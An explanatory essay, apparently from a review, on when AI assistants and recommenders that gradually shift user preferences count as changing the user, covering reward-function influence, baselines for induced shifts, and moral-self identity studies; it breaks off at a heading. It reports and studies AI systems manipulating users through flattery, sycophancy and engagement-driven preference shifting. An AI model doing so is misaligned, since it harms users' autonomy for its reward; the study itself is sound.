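# When an AI Assistant's Gradual Influence on a User's Preferences Counts as Changing the User

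## Preferences, values and influence

Chat assistants and recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs, posts or products a person sees, can change what their users want as well as supply it. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study this as preference change. They disagree about when it remains ordinary persuasion or habit and when it becomes something done to a person without consent. Parents, friends, advertisers and illnesses also change people's preferences, so showing that a system influenced someone does little to settle that question.

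Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. In the fuller version, the assistant helped change her mind. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than steady encouragement to eat well. Alice now eats fast food routinely and without guilt. She is truly content and endorses the assistant's influence, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative. The assistant need not have lied to her, and any one of its soothing messages could seem kind.

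### How the systems learn from reactions

The assistant can change Alice without wanting to. Its behaviour comes from training by reinforcement learning. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) gives the score when the system takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. The training algorithm tries out actions, records the scores and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total, R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, over some period.

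Suppose that Alice scores each evening from 0 to 10 and that training adds up her scores over ten evenings. Encouraging her to cook earns 5 every evening, for a total of 50. Soothing her earns 2 on each of the first three evenings, while she still worries, and 9 on each of the other seven, for a total of 69, so training will favour soothing. The total leaves out what Alice originally asked for, and it treats her scores as if her standards were the same on the first and last evenings. Carroll and colleagues make the change explicit by writing the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind at the time, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The same dinner can then score badly under one θ and well under another.

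Recommenders mostly learn from behaviour. The system predicts what a user will click, watch or buy from her past behaviour and that of people with similar histories, shows her the items she is most likely to choose, and uses her response for the next prediction. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that platforms had largely given up systems that also drew on users' own ratings, because those systems predicted behaviour less well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) spells out the assumption behind this approach, which is that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. A system that took this assumption literally and inferred a weak chess player's wishes from the player's moves would wrongly conclude that the player wanted to lose.

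A chat assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then show people alternative replies, ask which is better, and use the answers to build a reward model, which predicts the reply a person would pick. Reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to give replies that score well. People judge the replies after reading them, so they may prefer one because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out something awkward. Carroll and colleagues trace sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to this process. The judges are usually paid raters or other users, so an ordinary assistant can be inclined to soothe Alice before she first uses it, even though nobody trained it on her.

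Memory across sessions lets an assistant adapt to Alice in particular by adding notes about her to its context, without changing the policy as training does. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends that assistants infer and store a user's goals and values over a long history, as well as her past actions. An assistant with such notes can repeat in June the kind of reassurance that worked in March. It can also hold Alice to her original instruction long after she has changed her mind for good reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of this danger, which is the opposite of changing the user: an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

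### What may have changed in Alice

Fast food now arrives at Alice's door, and several different changes in her could explain it.

Alice's beliefs may have changed. Perhaps the assistant convinced her that her condition is less dangerous than she feared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example of how beliefs drive preferences. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well stop buying it if she stops believing this, even though she cares about her teeth as much as before. If Alice's new belief is true, she is simply better informed, but if it is false, she may go back to eating salads once it is corrected.

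An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing or action, such as Alice's disapproval of the burger chain on her street. A taste is a liking that needs no further reason, such as her enjoyment of salt and crunch. A habit is a behaviour repeated with little thought. Franklin and colleagues class habits as automatic motivation, and attitudes and beliefs as reflective motivation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe research that explains habitual action as a way to avoid the effort of planning. Alice may place the same order every Friday out of habit and still say that she would rather have had soup.

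A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, such as a burger over soup tonight. Beliefs, attitudes, tastes and habits can all shape it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it includes the order of the options but not the reasons for that order. Many of those reasons come from values, which have more content. One of their examples is health, a term that both describes a condition and presents it as good.

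According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, whereas values are desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as standards for judging them. If Alice values health, this should influence different choices, such as whether she takes the stairs or makes time to sleep. Values also compete, and a person's *value priorities* are the relative weights she gives them in a particular judgment. Alice could care about health as much as ever but give comfort more weight on an evening when she is tired.

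These differences matter because the complaint against the assistant depends on whether it gave Alice a false belief, left her with a lazy Friday habit or weakened her concern for her own health. A burger order is evidence for all three. Carroll and colleagues concede that current methods of learning from people's reactions do not distinguish these changes from one another, or from moods and hunger, which is why they speak of changing "cognitive states". They observe that a person who refuses breakfast just after eating it has hardly changed her preferences in any interesting sense.

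### No untouched original

Psychology offers little support for the idea that Alice had settled wants which the assistant then disturbed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers of momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which are all present at once and often conflict. Alice's preferences conflicted from the start, because she wanted fries and also wanted the assistant to help her resist them by refusing to order them.

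The layers also change on their own. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and social approval, older adults to emotional stability and close relationships. Delay can also reverse a choice. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that, over months of use, an assistant's users change their goals because their lives change. Some theorists reply that these changes are only on the surface and underlying preferences stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four considerations against this view: explanations by imitation and habit formation work well, behaviour shifts with hormones and blood sugar, people remember outgrowing their childhood pleasures, and ideas such as refining a taste or restraining oneself make little sense if preferences never really change.

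Some preferences form only when someone asks about them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic describes the best-known evidence, an experiment in which he and his colleague Lichtenstein offered people two bets in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both had an average gain of nine chips, at 25 cents a chip. Participants first chose a bet and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the long shot.

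Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the sums of money when they price a bet and more on the odds when they choose between bets. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some of the bets paid out in things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. It is hard to say which bet a person "really" prefers when two reasonable ways of asking give opposite answers. Alice may likewise give different but sincere answers to an assistant that asks "the usual?" and one that asks what she would like to have eaten by the end of the week.

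Researchers dispute how far preferences are constructed. Slovic himself reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of preferences about states of health, found signs that preferences develop during questioning in only a minority of people. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses Simonson's argument that his field has overstated construction and that some preferences are inherent. Part of the disagreement is over the word "constructed". If it means only that context has some influence, then every preference is constructed, as the review *Values and preferences* contends. The research that Kanwal and Tran survey suggests a more useful distinction, because it finds that making a choice changes later liking mostly when the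 initial preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant can probably influence what a user wants for dinner more than whether she wants to stay alive.

Still, the remaining evidence is enough to rule out one simple test, which would condemn any influence on a self that nobody had influenced before. Alice's wish to eat well already had causes, most obviously her illness. The assistant also can't avoid influencing her, because the order of a menu affects her whether salads or burgers come first. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure interaction "are never neutral". That doesn't make every influence acceptable, since people can still be cheated even though they owe most of their character to parents and accident.

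### Three claims in one sentence

"The assistant changed Alice" may mean that her preferences have changed, that the assistant caused the change, that the change wronged her, or that it made her in some sense a different person. People easily move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs its own support.

Showing a difference requires measuring Alice's preferences at two times and, given what happened in the casino, asking in the same way both times. The change is also hard to date. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants can keep up with users' changing preferences, separates the moment a preference changes from the moment the user expresses it. Alice's first fast-food order could come weeks after she stopped caring. A measured difference may also fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people reported somewhat different value priorities after using a chatbot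 as a thinking partner, even though the conversation had named no values, but the effect was short-lived. A temporary shift can matter a good deal if Alice makes a decision while it lasts, but it is weak evidence that Alice herself has changed.

Showing that the assistant changed Alice's preferences requires comparing them with how they would have developed without it. A new job, a recovery or a flatmate who hates cooking could have led her to place the same orders, and we can seldom tell which did from a transcript of her chats. Experimenters deal with this by assigning people to conditions at random. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen (2026)* reports early experiments in which people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the purpose next time. But the experimenters had asked them immediately, so the answers might have reflected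 only what was freshest in mind. They therefore ran a month-long study with OpenAI, in which participants talked to an AI daily and were randomly assigned to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Such a design can isolate the effect of what people talk about. Measuring the effect of using an assistant at all also requires a comparison with people who use none or use it less. Both comparisons yield averages over groups, which are only indirect evidence about Alice.

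Showing that the change wronged Alice requires an argument about what people owe one another, such as honesty or respect for a person's right to run her own life, and no experiment can settle that. Whether she has become someone else is a separate question, and answering it requires an account of which traits make her who she is. A lie about her blood test would wrong her even if it changed only one belief, while a good therapist might change her profoundly and earn her thanks. Carroll and colleagues mention therapy chatbots and educational assistants as systems whose influence may be the main reason to have them.

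They also find that the mathematics of a case may not determine whether the influence is acceptable. Influence that looked sinister can look welcome when only the story changes and the actions and scores stay the same. Suppose Alice's first request came from an eating disorder, the "unhealthy" food was an ordinary dinner, and the assistant gradually soothed her dread of eating it. The scores, the soothing and the size of the change could all be the same as before, but most people would be glad of the result.

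## Change compared with what would have happened anyway

Alice's assistant turned her towards fast food, but a flatmate who hates cooking might have done the same. The causal test therefore counts a system as having influenced someone only if her preferences develop differently from how they would have developed without it. Her baseline is how her preferences would have developed without the system, and the induced shift is the difference the system makes.

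### Two readers

Suppose that every evening an app offers Nadia a long article and a video clip on the same subject. In January she chooses the article 60% of the time. Over the year she uses an assistant that suggests things to read and watch, and by December she chooses the article 40% of the time. But Nadia also has a baby in March, and without the assistant she would still have dropped to 55%.

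- Total change: 40 − 60 = −20 points
- Change that would have happened anyway: 55 − 60 = −5 points
- Induced shift: 40 − 55 = −15 points

Omar uses the same app and chooses the article 60% of the time in both January and December. He had just enrolled on a history course, which would have raised his share to 70%, but the assistant kept giving him the mix he already liked. His total change is zero, and his induced shift is 60 − 70 = −10 points. A survey comparing his January and December answers would not show this shift. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for cases like Omar's, in which a system keeps someone's way of judging things from changing as it otherwise would.

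These percentages reflect preferences only because the app always offers one of each. If the assistant had stopped showing Nadia articles, she would have read fewer of them even if she liked them as much as ever.

### The formal definition

Engineers often model a system that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each new situation depends only on the previous situation and the action, and the reward function never changes. In the *dynamic reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues, the person who gives the scores can change as well. It has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

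- S is the set of possible situations s in the outside world, such as what the app has to offer tonight.
- Θ is the set of states of mind θ that the person could be in. Nadia in January has one θ and Nadia in December has another.
- A is the set of actions a open to the system, such as suggesting a clip.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the next situation and the next state of mind will be sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given the present ones and the system's action.
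- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happened. There is one such function for every θ.

The main difference from the ordinary model is in T, which lets an action change θ as well as the situation. Tonight's clip may therefore affect how Nadia scores tomorrow's clip.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the available actions amounts to doing nothing. The inaction policy, π_noop, takes this action every time. Over H steps the person passes through a series of states of mind, ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁). Chance plays a part in this, so each policy gives a probability distribution over possible series. The distribution under inaction, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), is the person's *natural reward evolution*. A policy π influences the person's reward function if

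P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

In the simplest example, Bob's recommender can either show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. He is certain to remain ordinary if the recommender always does nothing and certain to become a believer if it always shows him the theories, so the policy of always showing them influences him. In a setting where no policy could change Bob's path, he would be "uninfluenceable".

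The definition compares whole paths, so a shift counts even if it fades before the end, as the change in value priorities did in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. It also compares whole distributions, not just their averages. An assistant might be equally likely to raise Nadia's share of articles by 15 points or lower it by 15, depending on which suggestion it happens to make first. On average she would end up where she would have been without it, but the assistant would have influenced her either way. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the distance between a person's *expected* preferences under the system and under a reference baseline, and in this case that distance could be zero.

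Since the definition is about effects, a system can meet it by accident. The system has an influence incentive only if every best policy for its objective has such an effect.

### Forecasting the shift in simulated users

Nobody can observe Nadia's year both with and without the assistant, so researchers have to estimate one of the two paths. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make this estimate before a company releases a new recommender. They used the kind of records platforms already keep, which show the items earlier recommenders showed each person and the ones that person chose.

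They represented a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, written uₜᵀxₜ, gives the item's value to that person. They also assumed a choice rule under which people are more likely, but not certain, to choose higher-valued items. A neural network then estimated each person's current preferences from her history. They used the choice rule to predict her next choice from this estimate, and trained the network to make these predictions more accurate.

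To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it draw up a list of items for the modelled user, simulated her choice, added that choice to her history and repeated the process. Many runs gave a range of preferences she might end up with.

The researchers named a few changes that they were prepared to trust, called these *safe shifts*, and treated large departures from them as a reason to investigate. They did not try to define a bad change. One candidate for a safe shift, which they described as very crude, was no change at all from the person's initial preferences. Another was the "natural" shift, ideally how a person's preferences would develop if she knew about everything on offer and had full control over her own development. Since no such person exists, they substituted someone whose recommender picks items at random.

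They measured the distance from a safe shift by

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ^safe],

where E is the average over chance, xₜ is the item the person chose, uₜ is her preferences under the recommender and uₜ^safe is what they would have been under the safe shift. If a clip is worth 8 to Nadia as she has become and would have been worth 3 to her otherwise, it adds 5 to the distance. Only chosen items count, so if she lost her taste for something that the recommender never offered, the measure would not register the loss.

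The researchers tested this on simulated users because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check a forecast. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories, representing each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users all started near 130° and gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in certain parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving their preferences there.

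One study compared three recommenders. The first optimised for engagement at the next step only, and the second used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long run. The third also optimised for the long run, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement, to the value of the chosen items under users' initial preferences, and to their value under the preferences users would have developed anyway (the natural shift).

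| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value under their initial preferences | Value under the natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, penalised for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users' preferences into one region of the circle. Judged by the preferences users would have had with a random feed, the items they chose had negative value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

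Carroll and colleagues calculated these figures from the users' true preferences, which they knew because the users were simulated. When they used the network's estimates instead, they still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But they estimated the unpenalised recommender's value under the natural shift at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on the estimates would have chosen the better system but badly underestimated how far the worse one shifted users' preferences.

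The experiment showed that the method could work, but it gave little evidence about how often real recommenders move people in this way, because the researchers had deliberately built a world in which doing so was rewarded. They also warned that real preferences depend on beliefs about much more than what a feed is likely to contain. The choice rule would be difficult to design in practice, they added, although a moderately wrong rule did little harm in their tests.

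### From simulated users to real ones

Later work draws on real data, but only some of that work addresses the same question. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues used data to identify the factors that drive users' preferences. They dealt mainly with causes outside the recommender. In Nadia's case, such a method might help predict the fall to 55% that would have happened anyway, but not the further fall to 40%.

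*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined a case closer to Omar's. It used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to test whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over the years for readers to change their preferences. Only Amazon has the full record of what it recommended to whom, so the analysis had to rely on a biased fraction of the data. A trend over time would also not be enough to establish an induced shift, because the readers and the books on sale changed over the same years.

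With chat assistants, researchers have mostly turned to random assignment. If chance decides who uses the assistant, the groups should be alike on average at the start, and the control group's later path can stand in for the missing one. *Deflecting the Value Compass* writes out the subtraction:

τ = (μ_c,p − μ_c,1) − (μ_B,p − μ_B,1).

Here μ is a group's average score, c is the group that talked to a chatbot, B is the control group, 1 is the first measurement and p is a later one. Putting Nadia's figures into the formula gives (40 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −15. In the study, τ just after the conversations was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, toward personal over social values.

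The control group in that study read a fixed text, written by the same three chatbots, that restated the considerations in their dilemma. Comparing the two groups therefore isolates the effect of having a conversation, and excludes any shift in values that reading AI-written text causes equally in both groups.

*Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over repeated sessions with language models, found several changes that grew from session to session in the same way in every experimental group. Comparing the groups cannot show whether the models caused these changes, because people might also have changed as they got used to the study. A group that used no AI would help settle this, provided its members did something comparable with their time.

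*Long-term Measurements* describes other limits of trials. Trials tend to be short, and people who know that someone is logging their conversations use the assistant differently. Field studies are more realistic but give weaker evidence about causes, while simulations can look further ahead. A forecast of what a year with a new assistant would do to Nadia still has to come largely from simulation.

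### Every difference counts

Even with perfect measurements, the formal definition would be extremely broad, because ≠ counts any difference as influence. A shift from 55% to 54.9% counts just as a shift to 40% does. Because θ covers more than preferences, an assistant that tells Nadia her train is late has influenced her, and so has one that makes her laugh. An experiment also could not show that a system has no influence, because no finite sample can prove that two distributions are exactly the same. Anyone who applies the test has to decide how large a difference matters, so Kanwal and Tran propose limits on both the total shift and its speed.

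The definition also applies whether or not a change is welcome. Suppose the assistant teaches Omar to read graphs, and he comes to prefer articles with graphs. He would not have developed this preference otherwise, so the assistant has influenced him in the same sense that Bob's recommender influenced Bob.

The natural path may also be a bad one. Suppose a man gambles two evenings a week and, left to himself, would be gambling five evenings a week in a year's time. If an assistant keeps him at two, it has induced a shift of −3 evenings, which most people would welcome. An assistant with no influence would leave him to reach five. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but fails where a person's existing path involves such things as addiction, discrimination or violence.

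"Natural" is too generous a word for such a path, because the inaction policy removes one system and leaves the casino's advertising, the man's debts and his drinking companions in place. Carroll and colleagues described an ideal in 2022 that avoids this problem, in which a fully informed person controls her own development. But the man in the example is neither fully informed nor in control, so the ideal describes what ought to have happened to him rather than what would have happened anyway. People who disagree about what counts as good influence will probably disagree about that too.

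### Which baseline?

The result also depends on what replaces the system. In the experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, for example, participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

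Participants who talked to an AI were almost 25 points more likely to choose AI afterwards than those who talked to a human. But 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had chosen the AI before they talked to anyone, and those who then talked to the AI hardly moved from that starting point. Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human, found them less judgemental than expected, and shifted towards choosing humans. The questions before and after were not worded identically, so the before-and-after comparison is rough. Still, the choice of baseline affects whether the same answers suggest that AI draws people away from humans or that talking to a human draws people away from AI.

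We can extend Nadia's case in the same way. She ends the year at 40%, but her induced shift depends on what we compare her with.

| What we compare with | Articles chosen in December | Shift attributed to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia as she was in January | 60% | −20 points |
| Nadia without an assistant | 55% | −15 points |
| A world in which nobody has an assistant | 58% | −18 points |
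| A random selection from everything published | 40% | 0 points |
| Advice from a librarian | 65% | −25 points |
| Advice from her teenage nephew | 30% | +10 points |

An experiment that uses "no assistant" as its comparison will miss any effect that reaches both users and non-users. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar experiment before the 2018 US elections, in which people assigned at random to leave Facebook followed the news less and became less politically polarised. Their friends, however, were presumably still using it. The same problem explains the difference between the second and third rows of the table. If Nadia alone gives up her assistant, her friends still send her clips that their assistants found, and this accounts for three of the points she loses.

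The choice of comparison matters more as assistants spread. According to surveys that *Tailored to you* cites, about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults now use AI daily. Someone who uses none may be unusual in other respects, and a person who loses access will often turn to a search engine that has its own AI. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that inaction can be hard to specify, and argue that developers should be especially cautious about influence in those cases.

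A neutral system is easier to arrange. Social media studies have most often used a feed that shows the newest posts first, though some have used random recommendations. The chatbot equivalent is a conversation with no persuasive aim. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used such conversations as its comparison and found that only chatbots instructed to change people's moral judgements did so. This is good evidence about the effect of the instructions, but the comparison would not reveal an effect that all chatbots share.

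Neutral systems may also change people. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies a mathematical model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A person's preferences p and an item q are arrows of length one, and her liking for the item is pᵀq, which lies between −1 and 1. After she sees the item, her preferences become p + η(pᵀq)q, rescaled to length one, where η sets how impressionable she is. With η = 1, a liking of 0.5 rises to 0.76 after one viewing and 0.92 after two, while a dislike of −0.5 deepens to −0.76 and then −0.92. Earlier work on this model had shown that if everyone sees the same items, even randomly chosen ones, the population eventually splits into two opposing camps. The model may exaggerate this effect, because real people also get bored with content they like. But it gives a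 reason to doubt that a random feed leaves people's preferences unchanged, and the "natural" shift in the 2022 simulations relied on a random feed.

Dean and Morgenstern aimed to keep people's preferences close to where they started. They show that a recommender can roughly achieve this, if the available content is varied enough, by choosing a mix of items whose effects balance out. That would suit anyone who takes the person's starting point as the baseline. But if the baseline is how the person would otherwise have developed, this approach deliberately influences them, and it would do to Omar exactly what his assistant did.

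A human adviser is a sensible baseline when the assistant replaces one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor, since nobody expects a pupil to finish a course with the same tastes she had at the start. But it is hard to decide which human to use. Nadia's interest in articles is 25 points lower than it would have been with the librarian and 10 points higher than it would have been with her nephew. Choosing the librarian assumes that reading more articles would be good for her.

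The choice of comparison is less arbitrary when someone has a decision to make. If Nadia is deciding whether to cancel her subscription, she should compare using the assistant with what she would do without it. Developers choosing between two versions of the assistant should compare those versions, and a school that plans to replace its tutors with software should compare the software with the tutors. These comparisons can give different answers about the same assistant without contradicting one another, so a claim that it shifted someone's preferences is incomplete without a stated alternative.

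## Changes of taste and changes of value

An assistant influences Nadia, by the causal test, whether it gives her a liking for jazz or makes her stop caring about her friends. Most people would say that *she* had changed only in the second case. The depth view turns this reaction into a test. It holds that a system changes a person, and not merely some of her preferences, only if it alters something central to who she is, such as her lasting values. A new taste or routine does not count, however large the shift.

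This rule would be convenient for designers, because assistants could recommend songs and dinners freely and only influence on a user's character would need close scrutiny. But the rule depends on knowing which traits are central, and its best support comes from experiments in which psychologists asked ordinary people that question.

### The moral self

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who survives a car crash because surgeons replace part of his brain. In some versions of the story, he thinks and acts as before. In others, he has lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that the patient was "still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could no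 longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

In another of their five studies, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait. They rated the person who had taken the pill from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). In a further study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each change in him would alter his true self.

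| Kind of trait | A pill removes it | It has changed in an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Memories | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

Losing one's enjoyment of rock music scored 29% and of a favourite food 28%, compared with 64% for losing empathy with people who suffer. Losing Alice's desire to eat healthily would fall in between, at 44%. Scores for memory loss varied widely, with forgetting how to ride a bike at 20% and losing cherished memories of time with one's parents at 53%. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that we keep track of who people are largely to know whom to befriend and trust, and that moral character is the best guide to this.

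The effect has held up fairly well. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they replicated it and extended the study to compare morality with ideology and religion. *Putting your money where your self is* summarises research on real changes, including a study of patients with neurodegenerative diseases in which moral change strongly affected how much people thought the patient's identity had changed.

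Strohminger and Nichols, however, put a desire in the "desires" group only if independent raters saw little or no moral content in it. The ratings therefore show only that desires without moral content seem less central than moral traits, not that all desires do. The line between moral traits and personality is also unclear, since some studies treat conscientiousness as a moral trait and others as part of personality. The brain surgery and the pills removed a trait completely, whereas an assistant is more likely to weaken one slightly. We can't infer from the rating for losing all empathy how people would rate losing a little of it.

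### "Not the same person"

*One—But Not the Same*, by Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, uses two examples to separate two meanings of "not the same person." A mother of twins who tells us that the person we met on Wednesday is not the same person we met on Tuesday is talking about numerical identity, the strict sense in which twins are two people however alike they are. When we say that a friend is not the same person after a life-changing semester abroad, we mean that she has changed a great deal, though she is still numerically one person.

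Starmans and Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many experiments on identity had failed to distinguish these meanings. Participants who denied that the patient was still Jim may have meant only that he had become very unlike his old self.

Schwenkler and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with extra questions. They told participants that Jim had grown up in Chicago, then asked whether the patient was born there and how many people were in the story, not counting the doctors. The conditions ranked in much the same order as before on agreement that the patient was "still Jim", although the difference between the ratings for lost memories (2.73) and lost conscience (3.22) was smaller and not statistically significant. But 93% of those who read that he had no conscience counted one person in the story, as did 91% of those who read that he had no memories and 86% of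 those who read that he had not changed. Nearly everyone also agreed that the patient was born in Chicago.

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, used people's feelings of duty to test whether they think a changed person is someone else in the strict sense. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them, and that a doctor could save only one. When both patients had lost their consciences, 23% of participants would save neither, compared with 5% when both had lost their memories. But people may be reluctant to save someone who has become heartless without thinking that he is someone else. And in a preregistered second study about whom participants would care for at home, ratings of identity were no lower after a loss of conscience than after a loss of memories or no psychological change.

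These experiments give little reason to think that an assistant could turn Alice into a different person in the strict sense. The depth view requires only the looser idea that a person can change in what is central to her, which the moral-self research does support. The strict claim would also undermine Alice's complaint, because if the assistant had replaced her with someone new, the new woman could not object that it had changed *her*.

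### The same choice for different reasons

Suppose an employer in another city offers Maya a better-paid job, and her partner would rather stay where they are. In a simple model, she scores each option x for how well she believes it would serve her career, c(x), and her relationship, r(x). She then multiplies each score by the weight she gives to that consideration:

V(x) = w_c · c(x) + w_r · r(x)

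At first her weights are 0.4 for career and 0.6 for relationship. Moving scores 9 for career and 3 for relationship, so its value is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4. Staying scores 4 and 8, which gives 6.4, so she prefers to stay. She talks it over with an assistant, and by the next morning she prefers to move.

She may have learned something that changed one of her scores. For example, if the assistant suggested asking her partner how he felt about his job, and he said he hated it and would gladly look for another, the relationship score for moving might rise from 3 to 6. Or the conversation may have dwelt on her career prospects so much that, without learning anything new, she came to give career a weight of 0.6 and her relationship 0.4.

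| | Value of moving | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| After a change in her beliefs | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| After a change in her weights | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Maya makes the same choice either way, but on the depth view only the change in how much weight she gives different considerations could be a change in her. As with Alice, correcting a false belief should reverse a preference based on it, but not one based on new weights.

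Some changes of belief are deep, however. A man who stops believing in God may then change how he spends his Sundays, whom he marries and what he fears. Participants in the pill study rated the loss of religious piety at 52%, higher than the average for memories or desires.

Not every change in weights is deep. *Deflecting the Value Compass* distinguishes the broad order of a person's values, which usually changes over years, from the values active in a particular judgment, which respond quickly to context. The active values better predict what the person will choose at that moment, so Maya could sign the contract because of weights that last a single evening.

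### A shift that lasted for one task

Rahman, Sadek and Desai published that experiment in September 2026. They designed it to see whether an ordinary conversation could change the active values. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas. One dilemma was much like Maya's. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In a third, a young man was about to leave a household that depended on him. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people and rated how much each person was like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

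Participants handled the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the middle one, 150 of them discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the control group read a fixed text. The researchers told the chatbot to act as a "thinking partner" and not to argue for any values or recommend a decision.

The main score was the average rating for personal values minus the average for social values. Personal values are openness to change and self-enhancement, which includes achievement. Social values are conservation, which includes security and tradition, and concern for others. All the groups started slightly on the social side, and the three that talked to a chatbot crossed to the personal side. Their shifts relative to the control group ranged from 0.31 points for Gemini to 0.43 for ChatGPT. Dividing these shifts by 0.84, the standard deviation of scores at the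 start, gives effect sizes of d = 0.37 to 0.51, similar to those in experiments designed to change people's value priorities.

After the last dilemma, which took participants about six minutes, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points. By the depth test, the chatbots changed what people gave weight to during one judgment but didn't change their lasting values. The experiment can't rule out a small lasting effect, since each group had only 50 members and the study lasted a single session.

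The shift came mostly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings for concern for others fell very little. It is unclear how much of the shift the chatbots' words caused, because the people who talked to them also spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma, and the extra reflection may have had an effect. The researchers did not score which side the participants' written advice favoured, so we do not know whether participants recommended more self-interested choices while the shift lasted.

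### Moral judgments two weeks later

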